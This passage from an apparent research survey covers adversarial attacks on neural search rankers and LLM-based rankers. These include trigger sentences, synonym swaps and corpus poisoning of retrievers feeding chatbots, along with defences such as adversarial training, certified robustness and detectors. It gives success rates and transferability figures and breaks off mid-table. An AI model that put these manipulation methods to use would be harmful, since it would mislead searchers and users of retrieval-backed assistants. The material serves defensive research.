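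Bigdeli and colleagues attacked MiniLM with black-box access, seeing only its rankings. The CRAFT attack added about 20 tokens to each passage, and the EMPRA attack added about 30. The researchers also tested the altered passages on four other rankers. The table shows how often the stronger version of CRAFT moved a passage into the top ten, depending on where MiniLM originally ranked it.

| Ranker | MS MARCO, from 51st–100th (%) | MS MARCO, from 996th–1,000th (%) | TREC 2019, from 51st–100th (%) | TREC 2019, from 996th–1,000th (%) |
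|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 44.5 | 22.2 | 79.5 | 56.9 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 43.1 | 23.5 | 72.3 | 52.6 |
| ELECTRA | 43.1 | 17.0 | 76.2 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding (smallest) | 27.6 | 4.6 | 53.7 | 26.5 |
| RankZephyr | 19.0 | 5.6 | 41.1 | 23.5 |

On MS MARCO, EMPRA moved 43.5% of the easier passages into MiniLM's top ten, nearly as many as CRAFT. It moved only 10.7% of those from the bottom of the list there, half as many as CRAFT.

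The MS MARCO figures probably understate how well both methods work. The researchers began with 1,000 queries and trained CRAFT on 800 of those for which their sentences had worked well. The 200 left for testing included all 125 queries for which the sentences had not worked well enough. The TREC queries were not selected this way, and every method did better on them.

The strongest evidence of harm from any of these attacks comes from passages at the bottom of the list. A passage ranked near 1,000th is very unlikely to answer the query, but adding one sentence that also doesn't answer it moved more than half of these passages into MiniLM's top ten on the TREC queries.

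RankZephyr, a reranker built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, was the hardest to manipulate in most of these tests. It orders 20 passages at a time, moving ten places up the list after each group. A passage from the bottom must therefore finish in the upper half of each group to keep rising, which may partly explain RankZephyr's resistance. PRADA raised only about a quarter of the passages, and the triggers from *Order-Disorder* did no better on the MS MARCO passages ranked 51st to 100th. Other attacks had more effect. The triggers from *BERT Rankers are Brittle* raised 79.2% of the MS MARCO passages from the bottom of the list, although only 0.1% reached the top ten. EMPRA moved 13.5% of the MS MARCO passages ranked 51st to 100th into the top ten, and CRAFT moved 19.0%. On the TREC queries, CRAFT moved 41.1% of the passages in that range into the top ten.

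CRAFT's sentences transferred between models far better than poisoned passages did, probably because they rely on something that all these rankers reward. For the training data, the researchers required each sentence to include at least five important terms from the query and the top results, or close equivalents. In one example, a page about church employees' taxes ranked 72nd for a query about filling out an income tax return. Adding an opening sentence about how people fill out income tax returns raised it to 4th. BM25 would probably have rewarded that sentence too.

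An automated analysis of 100 failed attacks on passages from the bottom of the list attributed 67 to a mismatch of subject. In one case, a sentence about the length of a day on Venus failed to promote a page about how many days disability hearings take. The rankers apparently still detected that most of the page was about something else.

Bigdeli and colleagues write that CRAFT needs no access to the target ranker after training. But the procedure they describe still uses a ranker when it attacks a page, to compare several sentences in several positions and keep the best. The results on the other four rankers therefore better indicate what an attacker could do by practising on an open model and then publishing the page.

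### What would change on a live search engine

All six studies attacked models that the researchers ran themselves, so none gives a success rate for a live search engine. Liu and colleagues write that their research shows the vulnerability of ranking models like those used by Google and Amazon, but they tested neither company's models. Wu and colleagues say their black-box setting allows attacks on a real engine, but they didn't try one. The studies also can't show whether anyone has already used such methods on a public engine unnoticed.

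The biggest difference between the experiments and Google search is that the experiments ranked pages by text alone. Google also uses links, clicks and measures of site quality, and adding a sentence to a page changes none of them directly. These signals also make a surrogate harder to train. If a page ranks first because thousands of people clicked on it, a surrogate that uses only text will wrongly learn to associate the high rank with the page's wording.

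An attack's effect also depends on where the targeted model sits in the ranking pipeline. MiniLM reranked 1,000 candidates in the CRAFT experiments, so a passage at the bottom could move to the top. Google used RankBrain to adjust only the top 20 or 30 results, and an attack on a model in that position can't help a page that earlier signals ranked 900th. Poisoned passages may get past a dense retriever, but a later reranker or spam filter might reject those that are gibberish.

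PRADA's trial and error would be much slower on the web than in the laboratory, where the ranker scores an edited page at once. The attacker would have to publish each edit, wait for the engine to crawl the page again, and then work out whether the edit or something else changed the page's rank. Google keeps separate click counts for different places and devices, so the same page may have several ranks at once. Fifty edits could take months, and the engine might change its models in the meantime. None of the six studies retrained the target partway through an attack to see how much of the gain would survive.

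CRAFT depends least on these assumptions. Its sentences worked on rankers that had played no part in its training, so an attacker might not need to query the engine. A page that already ranks 15th because of its links and clicks might need only a small gain from a learned signal to reach the first page of results. Such a rise is more plausible than the 900-place jumps in the experiments, although these studies measured neither on a live engine.

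White-box attacks are more realistic against smaller search systems. A company that searches its own documents, or gives a chatbot a collection to draw on, can use an open retriever such as Qwen3 without changing it. Anyone who learns which retriever it uses can download the same parameters. If outsiders can also add text to the collection, such as through reviews or a public forum, they have nearly everything that Zhong and colleagues' attack requires. Such a system may have no links or clicks to weigh against the retriever's score, and an attacker's text competes with far fewer documents in a collection of a few thousand than on the web.

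## Whether exploits of learned rankers are harder to see

How hard an exploit is to see depends on who is looking. A reader sees the page, an automated filter scans its text and code, and an engineer wants to know why it ranks where it does. The table shows how visible six exploits are to each of them. The last column assumes a hand-crafted ranker for the first three exploits and a neural ranker for the rest, because those are the rankers they target.

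| Exploit | Would a reader notice? | Would a filter flag it? | Could an engineer tell why the page ranks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuffed text | Yes | Yes, by counting repeats | Yes, from each word's score |
| White-on-white text | No | Yes, if it processes the page as a browser does | Yes, from each word's score |
| Link farm | No, because the links are on other pages | Often, if the farm has a regular shape | Yes, by tracing the score back through the links |
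| Nonsense trigger | Yes | Usually | Partly: which words matter, but not why |
| A few swapped synonyms | Sometimes | Often | Partly, with the old version for comparison |
| Article in a style the model favours | No | Rarely | Not unless they already know about the preference |

### The argument that learned rankers fail quietly

Exploits of learned rankers are arguably harder to see, for two reasons. Nobody has a list of the features that a neural ranker rewards, so engineers can't foresee how authors will exploit it. Readers don't notice the exploits either, because the changes to the text are small or read well. The exploits would then last longer, since nobody predicts or reports them.

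Neural rankers and prompted language models can use features that no engineer has listed. This isn't true of every learned signal, since LambdaMART works only with features that engineers have listed.

The claim that these exploits are harder to foresee is weaker. Engineers can run an attack program on their own ranker before launch, much as Wang and colleagues did with BERT. Their search found that words such as "competition" and "rayon" lowered pages' scores for many unrelated queries. Adding the five most frequent of these words to highly ranked pages moved those pages down by an average of 83 places in lists of 100. No engineer would have guessed those words, but a program can find such words by searching, although engineers can't be sure it has found them all.

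A readable formula doesn't guarantee that its designers will foresee exploits either. Brin and Page designed PageRank, yet they overestimated how well redirecting its random jumps would protect it from manipulation.

### What people noticed

To test whether readers notice an attack, researchers usually mix attacked texts with untouched ones and ask annotators which were manipulated. Chen, He and colleagues (2023) used 32 texts of each kind and two annotators per text in *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models*. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2024) used 32 attacked texts per method and five annotators in *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*. *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (2023) reports a test with 50 texts per method and three annotators, and Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues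 (2024) recruited two annotators for *EMPRA*.

The table shows the percentage of judgements in which a text was labelled manipulated. IDEM, introduced by Chen and colleagues, uses a language model to write a short sentence linking the page to the query.

| Text | Chen and colleagues | *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks* | Liu and colleagues | Bigdeli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 31 | 11 | 10 | 50 |
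| Query words written over the text | – | 96 | 94 | – |
| Query added at the start | 64 | – | – | 50 |
| Swapped synonyms (PRADA) | 55 | 38 | 47 | 58 |
| Trigger chosen for rank alone | 50 | – | – | 53 |
| Trigger chosen for rank and fluency | 45 | 27 | 42 | 45 |
| Added sentence (IDEM) | 22 or 36, depending on settings | – | 21 | 37 |

Annotators caught almost all the crude stuffing. They also flagged PRADA's synonym swaps fairly often, although the method is designed to keep the text readable. This may be because some of the synonyms don't fit the context. In one *EMPRA* example, a passage about prenatal vitamins, PRADA changed "health care provider" to "health care purveyor" and "minerals" to "metallurgical".

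The added sentences were much harder to spot. Chen and colleagues' annotators flagged 22% of the texts altered by one version of IDEM and 31% of the untouched texts. With only 32 texts of each kind, the margin of error on that difference is more than 20 percentage points. Liu and colleagues' annotators flagged IDEM twice as often as untouched text, and flagged the team's own method, RL-MARA, 13% of the time. In three of the four papers, the least noticeable attack was the one the paper introduced.

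The *EMPRA* test is the least informative. Its two annotators flagged half of the untouched passages. They flagged 53% of those with a trigger chosen for rank alone, such as one that begins "aanatnat anyone canva taking". Their agreement on those passages, measured by a statistic called kappa, was 0.01, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Bigdeli and colleagues conclude that several attacks were less noticeable than the originals. But if annotators can hardly distinguish gibberish from an ordinary web passage, their verdicts on subtler changes mean very little. (They saw each passage beside a query, so perhaps they mistook irrelevance for manipulation.)

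All these annotators knew they were looking for manipulation, and Chen and colleagues chose computer science students who understood ranking attacks. Ordinary searchers have no such warning and would probably notice less.

Attackers seem to lose little effectiveness by hiding an attack. *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks* introduces a method called RELEVANT, which tries to promote a page for a group of related queries. Requiring its triggers to sound natural lowered the rate at which they succeeded for every query in the group from 55.8% to 48.6%, and lowered the share of texts that annotators flagged from 86% to 18%.

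Readers may also notice a bad result without suspecting manipulation. For the query "Can anyone take prenatal vitamins?", IDEM added "Children, not pregnant mothers, cannot take prenatal vitamins." to the start of the vitamin passage, which rose from 91st to 2nd. The sentence is grammatical, so a reader may not suspect an attack, but it is muddled at best, and the passage still doesn't answer the question. The annotators judged whether the text looked normal, not whether it deserved its rank.

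### Where nobody asked a reader

Some papers call their attacks imperceptible without testing whether people notice them. Wang and colleagues relied on adding only a few words, but acknowledged that the result would be less natural than text from other methods. In their later work on CRAFT, Bigdeli and colleagues say they aim for text that human readers won't notice, but they tested naturalness only with software.

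Other papers use a language model in place of a human reader. In *SentAttack* (2026), which attacks dense retrievers, GPT-4o-mini rated the fluency of 32 examples per method. The new attack scored 3.77 out of 5 and an older one 3.81. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) uses a model to judge whether a manipulated answer would look credible to an informed reader. *GEO-Bench* (2026) uses one to judge whether a product description contains text meant to influence a ranking system. Such judges are cheap and consistent, but a language model may rate machine-written text as more natural than a person would.

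*Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) asked people to compare two attacks and judge which looked less artificial. The test included no untouched text, so it doesn't show whether people would have noticed either attack. The researchers left out a third attack because its language was obviously unnatural.

In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), 20 people judged manipulated text and saw untouched text for comparison. The paper concludes that they could easily detect strings of nonsense, while text written as reasoning in favour of a product "remained natural". However, they rated the reasoning text a moderate 3.7 out of 5 for fluency and flagged it as manipulated 62% of the time. For home and kitchen products, the reasoning text moved the target product to first place in GPT-4o's ranking 81% of the time, against 33% for the nonsense.

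### What grammar checkers and language models flagged

Automated tests of naturalness often use perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives each of a text's $n$ words the probability $P(w_i)$ after reading the words before it, the perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i)\right)$$

If every word in a text had a probability of 1 in 40, the text would have a perplexity of 40. A word with a probability of 1 in 10,000 raises the average sharply, so swaps such as "metallurgical" stand out.

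Chen and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2, an older language model, and used Grammarly, a commercial grammar checker, to count language errors in 100 texts per method. The last column of the table comes from *EMPRA*, which used a classifier trained to recognise well-formed English.

| Text | Perplexity | Errors per text | Flagged by the classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 37.3 | 1.80 | 22 |
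| Query added at the start | 45.4 | 2.39 | 53 |
| Swapped synonyms (PRADA) | 94.4 | 5.51 | 69 |
| Trigger chosen for rank alone | 107.9 | 3.74 | 94 |
| Trigger chosen for rank and fluency | 50.9 | 2.40 | 53 |
| Added sentence (IDEM) | 36.4 | 2.31 | 28 |

Software was good at detecting the gibberish that had confused the *EMPRA* annotators, as well as the synonym swaps. It did much worse on fluent sentences. The classifier flagged 28% of the IDEM texts and 22% of the untouched ones. CRAFT's texts had a perplexity of 42.5 to 44.8, slightly below the originals' 45.1, and about the same number of errors.

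Perplexity also varies a lot between honest pages. The untouched passages in the table ranked between 51st and 100th, and those from the bottom of the list had an average perplexity of 50.5, almost the same as the 50.9 for passages with a fluent trigger. A filter strict enough to catch the triggers would therefore reject many honest pages too.

Good writing can make an exploit harder to see. When Bigdeli and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rewrite passages to rank higher, Grammarly gave the rewrites a quality score of 87, against 83 for the originals, and the classifier flagged only 16% of the rewrites. In the vitamin example, GPT-4's rewrite moved the passage from 91st to 33rd.

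A spam filter may also flag more texts from an attack that readers find less suspicious. Liu and colleagues ran a filter that detects excessive use of query terms. At one setting it flagged 29.4% of the IDEM texts and 22.6% of the PRADA texts, although their annotators had found the PRADA texts far more suspicious. IDEM's sentences read well but often repeat the query's words.

### What an engineer can fix

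Engineers can examine the ranker as well as the page, so they have more information than readers or filters. According to call notes released by the US Department of Justice, the Google engineer HJ Kim said that Google crafts most of its signals by hand so that they are fully transparent and engineers can troubleshoot and improve them. He thought Microsoft's reliance on machine learning made it hard "to know where to go" to fix a fault, and that deep learning had made this worse. He called Google's approach a big advantage over Bing, but the public notes give no example of a fault that Microsoft couldn't fix.

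The difference he describes is real, though. Suppose a page of average length repeats "medicine" 50 times, and the word has an IDF of 4. Under BM25 with $k_1 = 1.2$, an engineer can see that the word contributes $4 \times 2.15 = 8.6$ points. Lowering $k_1$ to 0.5 would cut that to 5.9, while an average-length page that uses the word once would still get 4 points. The engineer can calculate the effect on every other page before making the change.

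Now suppose the shop selling cold remedies opens its page with the nonsense trigger "relative someone pharmacy storm", and a neural reranker gives the page an invented score of 2.4. The engineer can delete one word at a time and score the page again. If removing "storm" lowers the score to 1.6, the word adds 0.8 on this page. But no single parameter controls the effect of "storm". A rule against the word would hurt pages about the weather, and the next attacker could try "hurricane" instead.

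Deleting words would be even less useful against an article written in a style the model favours, because the advantage may be spread over hundreds of words. Google's attempt to split DeepRank's output into more familiar parts might narrow the problem down to one of those parts, but no further.

Transparency also has a drawback. Kim said that outsiders could easily reverse engineer Google's page-quality score from its data, because the score is largely static and depends mostly on the site. A leak of internal documents had named parts of the ranking system without giving the curves and thresholds, but he thought the data would probably reveal them. He was worried that competitors would copy Google's work, but a spammer could also use the data to work out exactly how far to manipulate a page.

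### Repair without an explanation

Engineers can sometimes remove an exploit without understanding it by retraining the ranker, which may change the parameters the exploit depends on. Zhong and colleagues' poisoned passages, for example, rarely worked after the retriever's training changed. *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks* also tested attacks in a simulation where the target model became better at identifying anomalous documents. Every attack became less effective, and simple term spamming had difficulty achieving high rankings.

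RELEVANT still did best in that test, because it kept generating new changes as the ranker changed. Retraining also seems less promising against CRAFT, because its sentences worked on several rankers with different designs. Retraining probably works better on exploits that depend on one model's quirks than on those that use a preference many models share.

Engineers can also detect problems without understanding the model. If human raters find a page about disability hearings near the top of the results for a query about the length of a day on Venus, something is clearly wrong. Comparing two rankers could help engineers decide which pages to check. An unusually large difference in where they rank a page could point to an exploit, although it could also mean that one of them has matched the query to a good answer in unfamiliar words. *GEO-Bench* makes a similar comparison in research, testing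 whether language-model rankers and a conventional reranker respond to different signals.

Monitoring is much better at detecting irrelevant pages than undeserved advantages between good ones. In a contest run by Mordo and colleagues, their trained model kept winning most rounds even after an opponent's pages had become about equally relevant, so raters checking those results for relevance would have found nothing wrong.

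Understanding an exploit doesn't guarantee a quick repair either. Kim said that content farms paid students 50 cents an article and published thousands of articles on each topic. Google's engineers knew how the farms worked and could read the signals they exploited. Kim also said he started Google's page-quality team 17 years before the 2025 call, around the time the problem appeared. That would be about 2008, some three years before Panda, although Google may have made smaller repairs in between. The engineers had no constant to adjust, because the articles did contain the right words, so they needed a new signal for quality. None of the attack papers measured how long an exploit of a learned ranker survives on a live engine, so the claim that such exploits last longer remains untested.

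Content farms and link farms also weaken the claim that exploits of learned rankers are harder for readers to see. Both exploited hand-crafted signals in ways that readers missed. Someone who opened a link farm's target page could not see the thousand pages linking to it, and a content farm's cheap article on the right topic looked like any other article. Some exploits of neural rankers, such as gibberish triggers, are ones that readers can spot at once. Whether readers notice an exploit depends more on the kind of change the author makes than on whether the signal is learned.

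Exploits of neural rankers are somewhat harder to filter. Engineers can use a readable formula to decide what a filter should count, such as repeated words or pages with identical numbers of links. A filter for a neural ranker has to look for oddities in general, and fluent text may have none. The difference is clearest when an engineer tries to fix an exploit. If the signal is hand-crafted, the engineer can trace a page's score to its causes and calculate what a repair would do. An engineer working on a neural ranker may know that a page ranks too high, and even which sentence put it there, without knowing what other sentences would have the same effect.

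## Adversarial training, guarantees and detectors for neural rankers

Engineers can defend a neural ranker by training it on manipulated pages, by changing how it computes scores so that small edits provably have a limited effect, or by screening out suspicious pages before it ranks them. Researchers have tested all three defenses on open models and public text collections, so the results apply to neural rankers alone, without the links, clicks and hand-crafted signals that a commercial engine would add.

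### Training on manipulated pages

Adversarial training adds manipulated pages to a ranker's training data so that the ranker learns to discount the manipulation. This usually makes it worse at ranking ordinary pages. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, analysed this trade-off and proposed PIAT, a method meant to avoid it.

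They split a ranker's error into two parts. The natural error is the share of pages that the ranker puts in the wrong position when nobody has edited anything. The boundary error is the share that it puts in the right position but that an attacker could lift with a permitted edit, in this case swapping a limited number of words for synonyms. Together they make up the robust error:

$$R_{rob} = R_{nat} + R_{bdy}$$

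Suppose a ranker puts seven of ten pages in their correct positions, but replacing a few words with synonyms could raise two of those seven in the ranking. The natural error is 0.3, the boundary error is 0.2 and the robust error is their sum, 0.5.

Ordinary training works only on the natural error. The boundary error is hard to reduce directly, because measuring it requires the correct position of every page, and human raters label very few. But Liu and colleagues prove that it can't exceed the share of pages whose position some permitted edit would change:

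$$R_{bdy} \le \mathbb{E}_{d}\, \max_{d' \in B(d)} \mathbf{1}\{\pi_f(q,d) \ne \pi_f(q,d')\}$$

Here $\pi_f(q,d)$ is the position that the ranker gives page $d$ for query $q$, $B(d)$ is the set of permitted versions of the page, and the term in bold is 1 when the two positions differ and 0 otherwise. Software can estimate this without any labels, since it only compares the ranker's output before and after an edit. An engine that sorted pages by crawl date would score a perfect zero here and have a terrible natural error, so training has to lower both. PIAT's loss is a weighted sum:

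$$L = \lambda L_{nat} + (1-\lambda) L_{adv}$$

The first term is an ordinary ranking loss on labelled passages. The second penalizes changes in the ranking after an attack on some of the passages. In one of the three versions that Liu and colleagues tried, it is

$$L_{adv} = -\log \prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{k \ge j} e^{s_k}}$$

where $s_j$ is the score after the attack of the passage that ranked $j$th before it. The product is the probability of the original order, given the new scores. If three passages score 2, 1 and 0, the loss is 0.72. If an attack raises the last one from 0 to 3, the loss jumps to 3.53, and training pushes that passage back down.

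Liu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 and built training examples for 100,000 queries with PRADA, the synonym-swapping attack. They then attacked nine passages for each of 1,000 other queries. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average score across queries. A query scores 1 if its first relevant passage ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second and so on, and 0 if it falls outside the top ten. The last column is the percentage of attacked passages that rose at all.

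| Ranker and defence | Clean | Attacked | Passages that rose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.1874 | 0.1624 | 56.4 |
| BERT, no defence | 0.3831 | 0.3225 | 92.1 |
| BERT, trained on random synonym swaps | 0.3705 | 0.3315 | 63.2 |
| BERT, ordinary adversarial training | 0.3743 | 0.3451 | 55.1 |
| BERT, PIAT | 0.3910 | 0.3705 | 38.3 |

Ordinary adversarial training raised BERT's score under attack by 7% but lowered its score on clean passages by 2%. PIAT raised the two scores by 15% and 2% respectively, so the trade-off between robustness and clean ranking isn't inevitable. The balance still matters, because a very low $\lambda$ hurt clean ranking with little gain in robustness, and a very high one did the reverse.

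The BM25 row isn't a fair test of BM25, because the researchers reused texts built to fool BERT. Still, undefended BERT under attack ranked results far better than BM25 did with no attack.

### Whether the protection carries over

Liu and colleagues tested PIAT against the same kind of attack they used to train it. They acknowledge this limitation and that building the adversarial examples takes a lot of time.

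Adversarial training has uneven results against other attacks. *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two adversarially trained BERT rankers on about 40 TREC queries. Training one on small shifts to its word vectors, a method called PGD, lowered the success rate of adding the query to a document from 92.9% to 73.8%, but raised the success rate of adding text computed to match the query from 51.2% to 75.6%. Training the other on fluent triggers barely lowered the success rate of those triggers, from 29.3% to 26.8%, but lowered PRADA's from 78.6% to 31.0%.

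Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied this question more systematically with dense retrievers and rerankers. For most attacks, they added a penalty to the training loss whenever an edited passage outscored its original:

$$\max\big(0,\; s(\text{edited}) - s(\text{original})\big)^2$$

For query injection, training penalized the model when it scored an irrelevant passage containing the query above a relevant one. Training against one kind of attack often failed to protect against others. In particular, resistance to word swaps did not carry over well to inserted sentences and queries. Training on a mixture of attacks worked better, sometimes better than training on the tested attack alone, and it could also improve ordinary ranking.

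Each of their training examples contained one step of editing, while a test attack could take 512 steps and try 256 candidates at each. Tamber and colleagues found that less thorough attacks could make rankers look more robust than they were, so a low attack success rate is weak evidence of robustness unless the attack was extensive.

Adversarial training can also preserve ranking quality but give little protection. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) reports a preliminary experiment in which researchers trained a retriever on 7,000 poisoned documents. Ranking quality didn't suffer, but the rate at which poisoned documents reached first place fell by only 7.9% in relative terms, so an attack that had worked half the time would still work 46% of the time.

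Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, describe the trade-off as a frontier of models that can't gain robustness without losing ranking quality, or the reverse. Most common training methods left models short of this frontier, which may explain how PIAT improved both at once. Extra training data did more for robustness, while extra parameters did more for ranking quality. The researchers estimate that improving both by 10% in a retriever with 7 billion parameters would take 25 times the parameters and ten times the data. This estimate extrapolates a long way from models with fewer than 100 million parameters, and the researchers' measure of robustness also includes performance on unfamiliar subjects.

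### Guarantees from random word substitution

A ranker that has survived every attack tried so far may still fail against the next one. Certified robustness is a proof that no attack within set limits can succeed. A ranker is certified top-K for a query if no permitted edit to any page ranked below K can move that page into the top K. A top-ten certificate therefore does not rule out an edit that moves a page from 80th to 11th.

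There are too many possible edits to check individually: a 58-word passage with five choices for each word has about $10^{40}$ versions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem with CertDR, a method described in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*. CertDR replaces each word at random with one from a set of similar words, scores the result between 0 and 1, repeats this many times and ranks the page by its average score.

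Averaging limits what an attacker can gain. If the attacker changes "medicine" to "medication", the two words have many of the same neighbours, so the random versions of the old and new pages largely coincide. Let $o_i$ be the share of neighbours that the $i$th changed word has in common with its replacement. The average score can then rise by at most

$$\Delta = 1 - \prod_i o_i$$

With two changed words and an overlap of 90% for each, $\Delta$ is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. CertDR allows for an attacker who changes every word, so for a 58-word passage even an overlap of 99% gives a $\Delta$ of 0.44. It can certify the top ten only if the tenth page leads the eleventh by more than the largest $\Delta$ of any page below the tenth. The method estimates the averages from 1,000 random versions of each page, so the guarantee holds with about 95% confidence.

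Wu and colleagues tried to certify three rankers on 200 queries from each of two collections. The table gives the percentage of queries that received a certificate. Duet is an older neural ranker.

| Certificate | BM25, documents | Duet, documents | BERT, documents | BM25, passages | Duet, passages | BERT, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 3.0 | 9.5 | 15.5 | 12.5 | 7.0 | 14.0 |
| Top 5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 15.0 |
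| Top 10 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 9.5 |
| Top 30 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |

BERT earned more certificates than BM25 near the top of the list, but this may have more to do with CertDR's method than with any weakness in BM25. A missing certificate doesn't mean that an attack exists, and CertDR doesn't use what engineers know about BM25. Swapping one word for another leaves a page's length unchanged, so it can raise the BM25 score only by turning other words into query words. An engineer could therefore count the words on a page that have a query word as a synonym and calculate an upper limit on the score directly.

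Certification lowers ranking quality considerably. On the document collection, BERT's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.443 to 0.364, or to 0.226 when the researchers didn't first train it on randomly altered text. Scoring a page 1,000 times would also be far too slow for live search.

Wu and colleagues also report that CertDR cut PRADA's success rate on documents from 96.7% to 40.0%. The 40.0% figure covers only queries with a top-ten certificate, which would be six queries (3.0% of 200).

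### Guarantees from random masking

CertDR assumes the engineer knows the attacker's list of synonyms. RobustMask drops this assumption by masking words instead of replacing them. It makes many copies of a page, masks a random selection of words in each, and averages the copies' scores.

If a mask happens to cover every word that the attacker changed, the attacked page and the original look identical to the ranker. For a page of $T$ words with $k$ left visible and $R$ changed, the chance that at least one changed word stays visible is

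$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{T-R}{k} \bigg/ \binom{T}{k}$$

Masking 90% of the words in a 58-word passage leaves six visible. $\Delta$ is then 0.28 if the attacker changes three words and 0.89 if the attacker changes 17, about 30% of the passage. With only 30% of the words masked, $\Delta$ is 0.98 for three changed words. Heavier masking gives a stronger guarantee but leaves the ranker less text to score.

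The *RobustMask* paper reports certifying over 20% of top-ten candidates against any change to up to 30% of their content. However, the printed proof mistakenly limits the rise in score to $\alpha\beta\Delta$, where $\beta$ is the average score of the masked copies that still show a changed word and $\alpha$ is $1/\binom{T}{k}$. The derivation supports only $\beta\Delta$, because the average already accounts for the probability of each mask. In the example, $\alpha$ is about one in 40 million, so the printed condition would certify almost any lead, however small. The reported rates are well below 100%, so the software may not have used the printed condition.

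Liu and colleagues also estimate $\beta$ by sampling, which reflects typical attacks, but a guarantee has to cover the worst one. With $\beta$ at its maximum of 1, the tenth page would need to lead the eleventh by 0.89 to be safe from 17 changed words, and few neighbouring pages are likely to differ that much. The 20% figure needs recalculating before anyone relies on it as a guarantee.

RobustMask looks like a better practical defence than CertDR. On MS MARCO, masking 60% of the words lowered the mean reciprocal rank only from 0.343 to 0.341, while CertDR lowered it to 0.319. Masking 60% also cut the success rate of attacks that add the query to a page from 92.9% to 33.3%, and that of PRADA attacks from 78.6% to 33.3%. Masking 90% cut these rates to 11.9% and 23.8%. The paper's captions label these figures defence success rates, but its discussion treats them as attack success rates. RobustMask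 has to score each page 50 or more times, though the scorings can run in parallel.

### What a certificate leaves out

Even if the 20% figure is right, nearly 80% of top-ten candidates could have no certificate at that level. The definition of a permitted edit limits the guarantees further. Both methods compare two versions of a page word by word and assume that they have the same length. A sentence added at the start moves every later word to a new position, so almost the whole page counts as changed. To test such attacks, Liu and colleagues cut an equal amount of text from the end, which a real author has no reason to do, and treated the result as a replacement.

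The guarantee also applies only if the page has an unmanipulated original that ranks below the cutoff. A poisoned passage or an article from a content farm has no earlier version, and a search engine usually can't tell whether the page it crawled is an original or the result of an attack.

A broad certificate would also stop honest improvements from raising a page's rank. If no change to 30% of a page's words could bring it into the top ten, then replacing an irrelevant paragraph with the answer couldn't either. A certificate that covers only synonym substitutions avoids most of this problem, but it excludes the most harmful attacks.

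*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) describes a guarantee for another stage, in search systems that write answers. The method selects a subset of the retrieved documents and uses each document's rank as a sign of its reliability, so someone who had gamed the ranking would start with an advantage.

### Filters and trained detectors

Detection removes suspicious pages before the ranker scores them and leaves the ranker itself unchanged. *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023) compared detectors on about 10,000 attacked passages and their originals. The attacks were PRADA, fluent triggers, and IDEM, which adds a connecting sentence. The table gives the percentage of passages that each detector classified correctly, where guessing would score 50%. The trained classifiers use RoBERTa, a variant of BERT.

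| Detector | PRADA | Fluent triggers | IDEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 74.5 | 59.7 | 50.8 |
| Grammar model | 80.9 | 80.3 | 58.7 |
| Classifier trained on PRADA | 99.8 | 50.1 | 49.9 |
| Classifier trained on fluent triggers | 55.6 | 99.9 | 50.0 |
| Classifier trained on IDEM | 49.7 | 54.6 | 96.9 |
| Classifier trained on all three | 99.0 | 99.2 | 96.1 |

The trained classifiers were almost perfect on attacks they had been trained on and close to chance on the others. The one trained on PRADA caught none of the IDEM passages. A classifier learns any property that separates attacked passages from normal ones in its training data, much as a ranker learns shortcuts. Odd synonyms identify PRADA passages, but they don't help a classifier recognise the fluent sentence that IDEM adds. The grammar model, which was not trained on any attacks, did better than the classifiers on attacks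 that were new to them, except for IDEM, whose sentences are well formed.

Perplexity filters have become less useful as attacks have become more fluent. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested one on passages from a newer attack called DEJA. It measured the chance that a random attack passage has a higher perplexity than a random clean one, so a score of 0.5 means the filter is no better than guessing. The filter scored 0.548 on Natural Questions, 0.760 on HotpotQA and 0.197 on FiQA, a collection of finance questions. On FiQA, the attack passages usually read more smoothly than the clean ones. Reversing the filter to remove the smoothest passages would also remove the best-written clean text.

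Accuracy on equal numbers of clean and attacked passages also doesn't show how much a filter can damage rankings. Chen and colleagues put up to three attacked passages among the 1,000 candidates for each query, which lowered MiniLM's mean reciprocal rank from 0.392 to 0.360. The perplexity filter then lowered it to 0.273, and a filter for overused query terms lowered it to 0.122. At the setting used, the perplexity filter flagged about 26% of clean passages, so it would remove some 260 of them per query to catch one or two attacks. When the researchers loosened the filters enough to stop the damage, the filters caught almost no attacks.

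Only the classifiers trained on all three attacks helped, and only if they weren't given the query. A BERT classifier not given the query brought the score back up to 0.379. Given the query, it classified more passages correctly but lowered the score to 0.280. The attacks make poor passages look relevant, so the classifier had apparently learned to treat signs of relevance as evidence of an attack, and it discarded good answers.

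### Two detectors for injected text

Tamber and Lin trained two detectors to recognise query, keyword and sentence injection. Both used ModernBERT, a newer version of BERT, and were trained on the same kinds of injected queries and keywords. They differed only in the source of the injected sentences, which was ordinary MS MARCO passages for one detector and a collection of machine-written hate speech for the other. The table shows the error rates in percent.

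| Test | Trained on ordinary sentences | Trained on hate speech |
|---|---|---|
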